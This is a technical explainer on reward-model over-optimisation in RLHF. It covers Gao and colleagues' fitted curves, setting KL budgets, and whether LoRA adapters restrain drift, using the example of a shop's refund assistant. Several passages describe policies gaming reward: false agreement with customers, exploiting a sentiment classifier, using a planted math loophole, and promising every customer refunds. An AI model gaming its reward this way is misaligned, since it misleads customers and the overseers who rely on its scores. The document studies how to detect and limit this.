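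If training continues on the new messages, the policy also gets worse, because the share of refund messages that push the assistant towards the wrong reply has risen from 10% to 60%. The mix of messages can also determine whether a behaviour increases or decreases overall, because Shapira and colleagues' condition for rising flattery is an average over prompts. If a reward model discourages false agreement about delivery dates but encourages it about warranties, the net effect depends on what customers ask about that month.

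Corrections for policy drift don't address this. Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons by how likely the current policy is to produce the two replies, relative to the policy that generated them. They assume that prompts keep coming from the same distribution, so the probability of the message cancels out of this ratio. The shop could add a second weight for the change in its messages, and count the late refund requests in its old data more heavily. This would work only if the reward model can tell from the message when the customer bought the headphones. No old comparison mentions the new subscription, so there is nothing to reweight, and from the first day the reward model's scores on messages about it are extrapolations.

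## How far a fixed reward model can be pushed

The shop wants training to change its assistant, but not so much that the replies get worse. In the founding experiment on where this decline begins, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the rise and fall in gold reward. Later work has found the same general shape, but anyone using the curve has to refit its constants.

### The two fitted curves

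Gao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to ordinary instructions and used their 6-billion-parameter gold model to label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each frozen proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-n sampling.

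Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward since the start. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}} - \beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d).$$

In each curve, the first constant sets how fast gold reward rises and the second sets how strongly the curve bends down. These constants are unrelated to LoRA's $\alpha$ and the KL coefficient $\beta$. The square root of the KL is a natural scale for distance because, when scores are normally distributed, even a perfect optimiser's gain grows only with that square root.

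Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong near the start of a run. A version with a finite slope at that point extrapolated much worse, and a power law needed a third constant. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which keeps rising roughly linearly with $d$ while the gold reward falls further and further below it.

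Gao and colleagues link the two constants to the kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. They attribute the gap between the proxy reward and the gold reward that $\alpha$ alone would predict to selection for noise, and the bend, $\beta$, mostly to extrapolation. When a reader doubted that these effects separate so neatly, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, agreed that only part of the noise effect separates cleanly and called the rest "a bit blurry".

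The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts behave much less regularly. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 1,000 was a tornado (−0.34), and the best of 30,000 was a pothole (0.55). If the shop judged its assistant on a handful of messages, it could easily find a peak that would not appear in an average over many.

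### Finding the peak

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\mathrm{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} - 1}.$$

Substituting $d^*$ back in gives a maximum gain of $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*$. Gold reward returns to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}} = e\,d^*$, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

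For illustration, take $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 1$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.4$. Then $d^* = e^{1.5} = 4.48$, so the peak is at about 20 nats, and the whole gain has disappeared by about 148 nats. The last column treats the gain as points on the Bradley–Terry scale and shows how often a judge would prefer the trained assistant's reply to the starting assistant's:

| KL (nats) | Relative to the peak KL | Gain in gold reward | Share of the maximum gain | Win rate against the start |
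|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a quarter | 1.52 | 85% | 82% |
| 10 | half | 1.71 | 95% | 85% |
| 20 | equal | 1.79 | 100% | 86% |
| 40 | twice | 1.66 | 92% | 84% |
| 80 | four times | 1.10 | 61% | 75% |
| 148 | 7.4 times | 0 | 0% | 50% |

The fourth column does not depend on the constants, because at $u$ times the peak distance the formula always gives $u(1-\log u)$ of the maximum gain. The shop loses little if it misses the peak KL by a factor of two. For larger misses, overshooting is worse than stopping early. Going to four times the peak KL loses 39% of the maximum gain, while stopping at a quarter of it loses 15%.

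The peak's location is very sensitive to the constants because their ratio is in an exponent. Lowering $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ from 0.40 to 0.36 would move the peak to 35 nats, and raising it to 0.44 would move the peak to 13 nats.

### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger proxy reward models before the gain peaked. Gao and colleagues found that one value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ worked for every proxy size, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the illustration, lowering $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ from 0.40 to 0.35 would move the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raise the maximum gain from 1.79 to 2.24.

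More comparisons also helped, but only past a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Larger proxies generally improved faster after the threshold but did not reach it much sooner, although Gao and colleagues mention other internal results that contradict this. The threshold may be lower for the shop if it starts from a model that has already learned general preferences.

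Policy size mattered less than expected. Of the two sizes tested, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that workable KL budgets differ between model sizes, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably and well while using only a little KL. The two results are compatible, since a run can work well at a KL far below the one where gold reward peaks, but I would not reuse one model's KL budget for another based on only two policy sizes.

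The formula also gives a rough estimate of the gold reward lost by freezing the reward model. Suppose the shop divided the total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and trained a new reward model on fresh data for each. If the constants stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold reward would be higher by $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$. In the illustration, one replacement halfway to the peak would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. That is probably too optimistic, because each new stretch begins near $d = 0$, where the formula is steepest and least reliable. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

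### The KL penalty as early stopping

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to PPO did not increase the gold reward gained per nat of KL. They tried penalties of several strengths, and the curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower KL, but an unpenalised run stopped at that KL would have had the same gold reward.

At a given KL, policies trained with a KL penalty had higher proxy rewards than unpenalised ones but no higher gold rewards, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. leogao guesses that penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and that the extra steps exploit the proxy in some way. He also reports that the result depends on other training settings, and he is less confident in it than in the rest of the paper.

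Newer evidence suggests that a penalty can do more than stop a run early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions with and without a penalty. They stopped every run early, so a penalty that acted only as early stopping should have added little. The win rate against reference responses was 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without it for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 52.8% against 44.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one. They searched for the best penalty strength, which gave the penalised runs more chances to do well, but the differences are fairly large.

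They also tried resetting the reference, so that the penalty measures distance from a copy of the policy that is replaced every fixed number of steps. In a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model, resets gave higher gold reward than any fixed penalty strength at the same KL from the original policy. The win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, although a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing. Two policies at the same KL from the original can therefore differ a lot in quality, depending on how they were trained. This weakens any rule based on KL alone, including a stopping rule.

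A penalty may well help the shop and is still worth using. But the run also needs a stopping point, and choosing $\beta$ does not show where that should be.

### Why nats from different methods don't compare

The usual formula for the KL of best-of-n sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.2 nats for the best of 64 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this formula as an upper bound. The true KL can be well below it when a few replies have most of the probability. In the simplified case where the assistant either promises a refund or sends repair instructions, the formula gives 0.64 nats for the best of four, but the true figure is 0.22. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives another bound that depends on how likely the chosen reply was in the first place. The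 usual formula is close enough for long replies, because each one is very unlikely.

Each PPO update starts from the last one, and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO also needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Best-of-n sampling only changes how often the starting policy's own replies appear, based purely on their reward. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 64 replies averages about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and no method could achieve more than 2.5 with the same KL of 3.2 nats. PPO also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the reward, and those changes add to the KL.

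So 10 nats is an extreme amount of best-of-n sampling but may be a moderate amount of PPO. If the shop found that its reward model stayed reliable under best-of-1,000 sampling, which is 5.9 nats, that wouldn't be a reason to stop PPO at 5.9 nats or to assume that PPO is safe until then. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO had a larger gap between the rewards at first and reached a higher peak gold reward.

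KL can grow at different rates even under closely related update rules. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values based only on the ranking of the scores. In groups of eight, this makes the average squared advantage 1.7 times as large, and KL climbs faster than with GRPO. The shop therefore needs a new KL budget if it changes its update rule.

### The same shape without a reward model

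The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, all of which learn directly from stored comparisons. They tried seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. As the KL grew, the win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best within the first quarter of a single pass over the data.

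Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either formula. The choice between them matters mainly beyond the peak, because the whole gain is lost at four times the KL at the peak under the quadratic in $d$, but only at 7.4 times under the reinforcement-learning formula.

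Rafailov and colleagues explain the fall differently, because nothing scores new responses during DPO training. With a finite set of comparisons, many policies minimise the loss equally well. Suppose the data contain two responses, and annotators preferred each one once. DPO's loss is then lowest for any policy that favours neither, including one that puts all its probability on a third response that no annotator has judged. A frozen reward model has the same weakness with unfamiliar responses.

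### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how their constants depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) conclude in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget.

Their theory uses a simplified world with a large stock of possible responses. The gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$, so $p$ represents how much the comparisons made for some prompts help with others. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without regard to reward. After $M$ comparisons, no policy within the KL budget can gain more than

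$$\Delta \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two separate arguments. The first concerns the KL. For any quantity $f$, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL from the old distribution plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Let $f$ be $t$ times a response's reward above the mean, for some positive $t$. Under the starting policy the rewards are normal, so that logarithm is at most $t^2s^2/2$, and

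$$t\,\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2 s^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best value, $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, gives $\Delta \le s\sqrt{2K}$.

The second argument bounds the gain by the amount of data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them brings no expected gain. The best possible policy picks the highest reward among the roughly $2pM$ responses in the data that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

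To show that the bound is nearly achievable, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair to get their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of at most $e^K$ suitable responses and picks the best, which uses at most $K$ nats. For large budgets and datasets, this comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound.

Suppose $p = 0.01$. With 10,000 comparisons, the data term is $\log 201 = 5.3$ and the data-limited bound is $3.26$ standard deviations. With 100,000 comparisons, the data term is $\log 2{,}001 = 7.6$ and the bound is $3.90$. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the bound by about 20%, and another tenfold increase would raise it by about 14%.

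Aouad and colleagues advise that $K$ should grow with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. In the example, the two limits meet at 5.3 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 7.6 nats for 100,000. The shop can't adopt these figures directly because it doesn't know $p$. At 10,000 comparisons, $p = 0.001$ would give 3.0 nats and $p = 0.1$ would give 7.6. The figures also assume an optimiser that wastes no KL, and PPO wastes a lot. The difference between the two budgets is more robust, because once $pM$ is large, ten times the data supports about 2.3 more nats of ideal optimisation whatever $p$ is.

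The theorem does not predict a fall in gold reward either; its bound is flat beyond the data limit. Unlike a trained reward model, the proxy in the proof gives each response its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so pursuing a higher proxy reward can never lower the expected gold reward.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and optimised against each proxy by best-of-N sampling or by weighting the responses with $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the KL-penalised optimum. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any strength of optimisation.

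With the smallest proxy and best-of-N sampling, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and method, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root, since plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% in the first case and did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The square root's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies.

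The fits describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice about the budget. Aouad and colleagues increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. A shop that kept collecting comparisons on the same few messages might benefit even less from the extra data.

### What does not carry over

Both experiments used a reward model to supply the gold scores, so neither could detect mistakes in the human judgements behind those scores. leogao writes that most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective plausibly lies in the mismatch between labels and human intent. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than the synthetic curves show.

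The constants don't carry over to other setups. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and mostly default PPO settings, and the values of 1 and 0.4 used above are only illustrative. Neither experiment involved a LoRA policy, and Aouad and colleagues didn't train a policy at all. LoRA training can produce the same rise and fall, but the peak may come at a different point.

### Setting a provisional KL budget

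Lambert notes that much of the study of RLHF concerns how to use a "KL budget". The shop can estimate its budget from a pilot run with the same reward model, update rule, adapter settings and mix of messages as it plans to use in the real run. If it has fewer than a couple of thousand comparisons, it should probably collect more before running a pilot.

The pilot should use a weak KL penalty or none, so that it goes past the peak. The program saves the adapter at 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 nats, which are evenly spaced in $d$. Because KL without a penalty grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, a run that reaches 1 nat after 100 steps should reach 4 after about 200 and 9 after about 300.

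Staff then compare each saved assistant's replies with the starting assistant's on 300 messages that were not in the training set, without knowing which is which. They should check the replies against the shop's actual policy, including the purchase date, because a quick judgement of helpfulness could repeat the reward model's mistake. A win rate of $w$ corresponds to a gain of $R = \log\frac{w}{1-w}$ on the Bradley–Terry scale. Dividing the fitted formula by $d$ gives

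$$\frac{R}{d} = \alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d,$$

so a straight-line fit of $R/d$ against $\log d$ gives both constants.

If the win rate is 81% at 4 nats and 85% at 36 nats, these two points alone give $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} = 1.00$ and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}} = 0.40$, with a peak near 21 nats. But a win rate of 85% from 300 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points. A win rate of 83% at 36 nats would put the peak near 17 nats, and 87% would put it near 27. Using all six saved assistants narrows this range, but the exact peak is still hard to locate because the curve is fairly flat around it.

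I would set the budget at half the fitted peak, or about 10 nats here. If the fit is right, the shop gives up 5% of the gain. If the true peak is at 5 nats, a budget of 10 keeps 92% of the gain, while a budget of 20 would keep 61%. If the win rate is still rising at the last saved assistant, the peak can't be located from the fit, and the budget should be no larger than the highest KL that staff have judged. If the win rate never rises much above 50%, the problem is with the reward model or the update rule, and changing the budget won't fix it.

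The shop also has to check whether KL is measured per token or over the whole reply. The curves of Gao and colleagues use the KL of the whole reply, but *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses a target of 0.15 nats per token. That target comes to 15 nats over a reply of 100 tokens and 60 nats over one of 400.

The simplest way to enforce the budget is to stop training when the KL reaches it. Choi and colleagues do this to make their runs comparable. They measure the KL of a 1.7-billion-parameter model after 500 steps, then stop their larger models at the same KL, which takes about half as many steps. This is a fair way to match runs, but they did not choose the limit by looking for a peak in quality.

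The alternative is to adjust the penalty during the run so that the KL stays near a target. At each step, *Pixelis* multiplies the coefficient by

$$1 + 0.3\,e + 0.05\,a + 0.1\,c,$$

where $e$ is the measured KL minus the target, $a$ is the error accumulated so far, and $c$ is the change in the error since the last step. Fixed limits stop $\beta$ from becoming extremely small or large. A reading of 0.18 against a target of 0.15 raises $\beta$ by about 1% through the term in $e$. The same setting applied to whole replies, with a reading of 12 nats against a target of 10, would raise it by 60% in one step. Dividing the error by the target first would make that 6%.

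If the shop holds the KL at 10 nats instead of stopping there, the policy can keep changing while its distance from the start stays constant. The penalised runs of Gao and colleagues show that the proxy reward can then rise without a matching gain in gold reward. The shop should therefore also limit the number of steps, and stop before the budget runs out if checks during the real run show that the replies are getting worse. When it collects many more comparisons, it should retrain the reward model and repeat the pilot, expecting the budget to grow somewhat, but far less than in proportion to the number of comparisons.

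## What a low-rank adapter limits and what it does not

A KL penalty and a KL budget both limit how far the assistant moves from its starting point. A small adapter might also limit this movement, but adapters have over-optimised badly without a KL penalty. Sun and colleagues trained adapters without the penalty and saw no loss in win rate. They conjectured that LoRA acts as a regulariser, holding the policy near its starting behaviour, because it leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. If they are right, the shop could drop the penalty and perhaps worry less about over-optimisation, but the evidence for dropping it comes from short runs.

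### What the rank limits

When an adapted layer receives an input $u$, the adapter changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta h = \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}(a_i\cdot u)\,b_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$ and $b_i$ is the $i$-th column of $B$. Whatever the customer writes, the change is a mixture of the same $r$ directions. At rank 1 there is only one direction, and the message determines how far the output moves along it. This restricts how many different things the adapter can do at one layer.

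The formula does not limit the size of the change. Suppose that moving a layer's output by one unit along $b_1$ adds 1 to the log-odds of a refund promise. In the example with two possible replies, the assistant starts by promising a refund 10% of the time. Moving the output 2.2 units raises this to 50%, with a KL of 0.51 nats. Moving it 9.1 units raises it to 99.9%, with a KL of 2.29 nats, close to the 2.30 nats it would reach if the assistant always promised a refund. The weight change has rank 1 in both cases.

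An adapter also changes many weight matrices at once. Llama 3.1 8B has seven large matrices in each of its 32 layers, so a rank-1 adapter on all of them makes 224 rank-1 updates, and the early ones alter the inputs to the later ones. A low rank therefore doesn't guarantee any limit on the KL, though it might still slow the drift in practice.

### Training without a KL penalty

Sun and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA 7B against a frozen reward model from AlpacaFarm, an open platform for research on RLHF. Their adapter had rank 8, covered only the attention layers and held about 0.2% as many weights as the model. A pool of language models, standing in for human judges, compared the policy's replies to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. As a test of factual accuracy, the policies also wrote biographies of 183 people:

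| Policy | KL penalty | Win rate | Share of claims that were true | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 37.0% | 39.7% | about 12 |
| Full fine-tuning (AlpacaFarm's release) | Clamped | 46.7% | 34.5% | about 24 |
| LoRA | Clamped | 47.5% | 39.4% | about 16 |
| LoRA | None | 48.2% | 38.4% | about 21 |

The clamped penalty counts a negative log-ratio as zero. The last column multiplies the average number of claims by the share that were false.

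Without the penalty, the win rate was slightly higher and the share of true claims was only one point lower. But the biographies grew from 171 tokens to 218, so each contained about five more false claims. The extra false claims matter to a shop whose customers may act on any statement in a reply.

LoRA looks better than full fine-tuning on accuracy, even though the LoRA runs lasted 100 steps and AlpacaFarm's run lasted the equivalent of 40. However, this comparison relies on one released model, and both methods were run with a penalty. To show that LoRA makes the penalty unnecessary, Sun and colleagues would also have needed to run full fine-tuning without one. They acknowledge this, but they had two GPUs and the run needed eight.

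Without that control, the penalty may have been too weak to matter in so short a run. At a KL of 0.1 nats per token, a coefficient of 0.02 takes only 0.4 points off the reward for a 200-token reply. The adapter did not stop the policy from drifting either, since by step 180 the KL was six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one.

### Over-optimisation with an adapter

Sun and colleagues plotted win rate against KL for checkpoints from many of their runs. As KL increased, the win rate rose sharply and then fell more gradually. The best results came at about 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token reply. Gao and colleagues found the same general shape without adapters.

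The reward model's score grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL until about 0.16 nats per token, but the win rate was already falling after 0.12, so the adapter was over-optimising between those two points. To explore beyond 0.16, the researchers rewarded a larger KL, and the reward model's score then levelled off or fell. This is a different problem from over-optimisation, because the training was pushing the policy away from its starting point whether or not the reward improved.

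Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. They used PPO to train a LoRA adapter on Llama 2 7B to continue film reviews, with a frozen sentiment classifier that rewarded positive text. Without a KL penalty, the policy earned nearly the highest possible reward, but a 70-billion-parameter judge model rated its reviews close to zero for naturalness. Small changes in the penalty's strength also changed the policy's behaviour drastically.

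In another experiment, the reward was the average log-probability that a frozen language model gave to each token. The policy learned to write unnatural, repetitive sentences, which brought the reward to −0.19, or a typical token probability of 83%. Rita and colleagues chose the adapter settings that gave the highest average reward, so they probably selected settings prone to over-optimisation. A team that tunes its adapter by watching the reward curve would favour the same kind of settings.

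### Does a lower rank keep the policy closer?

Rottman and colleagues tried to explain why LoRA might restrain a policy. They derive an upper bound on the KL in a simplified model:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \mu e^{\mu}, \qquad \mu = \sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\| + \|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big),$$

where $k$ is the width of the layer's input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the starting matrices, $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes made by training, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. If the norms stay the same, going from rank 4 to rank 128 multiplies $\mu$ by 5.7.

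The model has one layer, yes-or-no outputs and plain gradient descent, and the derivation holds only for small changes. It also starts both adapter matrices at random values, whereas LoRA normally starts $B$ at zero, and it leaves out the factor $\alpha/r$. Rottman and colleagues offer the bound as intuition and do not claim that it predicts the KL of a real language model.

The $\sqrt{r}$ is doubtful even as intuition, because it comes from an unnecessarily loose step in the proof. That step bounds the length of a matrix times a vector using the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a matrix of rank $r$, this norm can be up to $\sqrt{r}$ times the maximum stretch. The maximum stretch already bounds that length by definition, so the proof doesn't need the $\sqrt{r}$. The paper also gives a version of the bound in which rank enters only through the size of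 the random starting matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the corresponding $\mu$ rises by only about 30% between rank 4 and rank 128.

The experiments show a much larger effect. Rottman and colleagues used GRPO to train three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K school mathematics problems, at six ranks from 4 to 128. The KL rose with rank in all three models, and was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed, with or without a KL penalty.

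Step size could explain much of this. Thinking Machines found that, with $\alpha$ fixed and the factor $\alpha/r$ in place, adapters of rank 16 and rank 256 learned almost identically early in training. The adapter's change is a sum of $r$ terms that are equal on average at the first step, so dividing by $r$ keeps the sum from growing with rank. If a program instead raises $\alpha$ in proportion to the rank, the first update at rank 128 is about 32 times as large as at rank 4. The KL would then rise with rank because the higher-rank adapters were taking bigger steps. Experiments on rank need to rule this out before attributing the rise to rank itself.

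#### The comparison with full fine-tuning

Rottman and colleagues also ran the control that Sun and colleagues lacked. They trained Gemma-3-1B with a rank-16 adapter and with full fine-tuning, each with and without a KL penalty:

| Method | KL penalty | Final training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | 3.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | No | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | Yes | Just below 4.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | No | Just below 4.0 |

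The KL also stayed about ten times lower with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that an adapter can replace a penalty, but all four runs used the same learning rate, $5\times10^{-6}$. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A shared rate is therefore much more aggressive for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. Full fine-tuning might have worked without a penalty at $5\times10^{-7}$, and the adapter might have drifted much further at $5\times10^{-5}$.

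The training reward itself collapsed, so this failure was not over-optimisation. The reward came from fixed rules about format and correct answers, which leave much less to exploit than a learned reward model does. The runs lasted only 300 steps and used one random seed. The result suggests that LoRA can make a short run more stable, but it doesn't show that LoRA keeps a policy from exploiting a frozen reward model.

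None of these experiments was a fair test, which would require training each method at its own best learning rate against the same learned reward model, without a penalty, and comparing gold rewards at equal KL.

### Enough capacity to learn an exploit

In Thinking Machines' experiments, rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning at mathematics when each method had its own learning rate. In larger runs on harder problems, models trained with LoRA also learned to check their own work and backtrack, as they did with full fine-tuning. These results give little reason to expect that an adapter will limit the damage from over-optimisation simply by learning less.

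Thinking Machines expected this from an argument about information. In a simple policy-gradient method, the advantage multiplies a gradient that depends only on the policy and the sampled reply, so the reward affects the update only through the advantage. If the advantage has $N$ distinguishable levels, one reply can supply at most $\log_2 N$ bits, however long it is. One of the mathematics runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which at one bit per answer comes to about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, and earlier work suggests that networks can store around two bits per weight, which would give the adapter room for about 6 million bits.

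The same estimate applies to the shop. A learned reward model gives more detailed scores than an answer checker, so suppose the advantage has 256 distinguishable levels, or 8 bits. Training on 10,000 messages with eight replies each would supply at most 640,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter could still hold more than that.

Evidence from learned reward models points the same way, with some exceptions. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Google's PaLM 2 S at several ranks, using one fixed reward model for each task and a KL penalty throughout. A larger model judged the results:

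| Policy | Harmless replies | Helpful replies (win rate) | Reddit summaries (win rate) | Correct app-control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 75.5% | 50% | 50% | 77.7% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2% | 57.9% | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4% | 61.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.6% | 63.0% | 87.0% | 81.6% |

Rank-1 adapters achieved nearly all of the gain on harmlessness and summaries, about 60% of the gain on helpfulness, and none of the gain on controlling apps. These adapters covered only the attention layers, which may have limited their performance.

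An adapter with enough capacity to learn the task may also have enough to learn an exploit. This is an inference, since neither Thinking Machines nor Sidahmed and colleagues looked for exploits at different ranks. But the film-review adapter learned to exploit its classifier, and many exploits are simpler than the task. A rank-1 adapter needs only to push all refund messages in the same direction to promise every customer a refund. Following the shop's policy requires it to push one way before day thirty and the other way afterwards, which depends on some internal signal of the purchase date. The exploit could therefore be easier for a very small adapter to learn than the correct rule.

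### Which directions the adapter may use

Restricting the update to a few directions can help if something other than the reward determines them. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole that let it earn reward without solving them. Under ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, fell to zero by the end of the second pass over the data.

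They then trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions in which each weight matrix's outputs changed, and confined the later reinforcement learning to those directions. With one direction per matrix, the model had not fully exploited the loophole after 400 steps, and its true reward after two passes was 0.514. With ten directions, the best true reward was slightly higher (0.541), but the protection began to weaken after about 200 steps.

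A rank-1 LoRA adapter is also confined to one output direction per matrix at any moment, but it learns that direction from the reward. If the loophole earns more reward, the adapter can turn towards it. Deng and colleagues' result suggests that the choice of directions matters more than their number, but they didn't compare their method with an ordinary adapter of the same rank, and they describe the work as preliminary. The shop could try their method, using staff replies that follow the refund policy as the clean examples.

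An adapter's few directions can also affect abilities the shop never meant to change. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, to the weight matrices, while full fine-tuning does not. LoRA models forgot less of their original training overall than fully fine-tuned models. Most of the forgetting in LoRA models came from the intruder dimensions, and shrinking them recovered much of what was lost with little harm to the new task. Intruder dimensions accumulated when models were fine-tuned repeatedly, which is a reason for caution if the shop plans to train one adapter on top of another.

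### When high ranks fail to learn

If rank 1 is often enough, a higher rank might seem wasteful but harmless. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found a setting in which high ranks failed completely. They trained the base version of Qwen 3 8B on hard mathematics problems using GRPO, with no earlier instruction tuning and no KL penalty:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
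|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

The differences up to rank 64 may be noise, since three full fine-tuning runs with different seeds ranged from 64.5% to 77.7%. The drop at rank 128 is far too large to be noise. At rank 64, doubling the batch size from 64 to 128 reduced accuracy from 73.1% to 8.7%, and a second seed gave nearly the same results.

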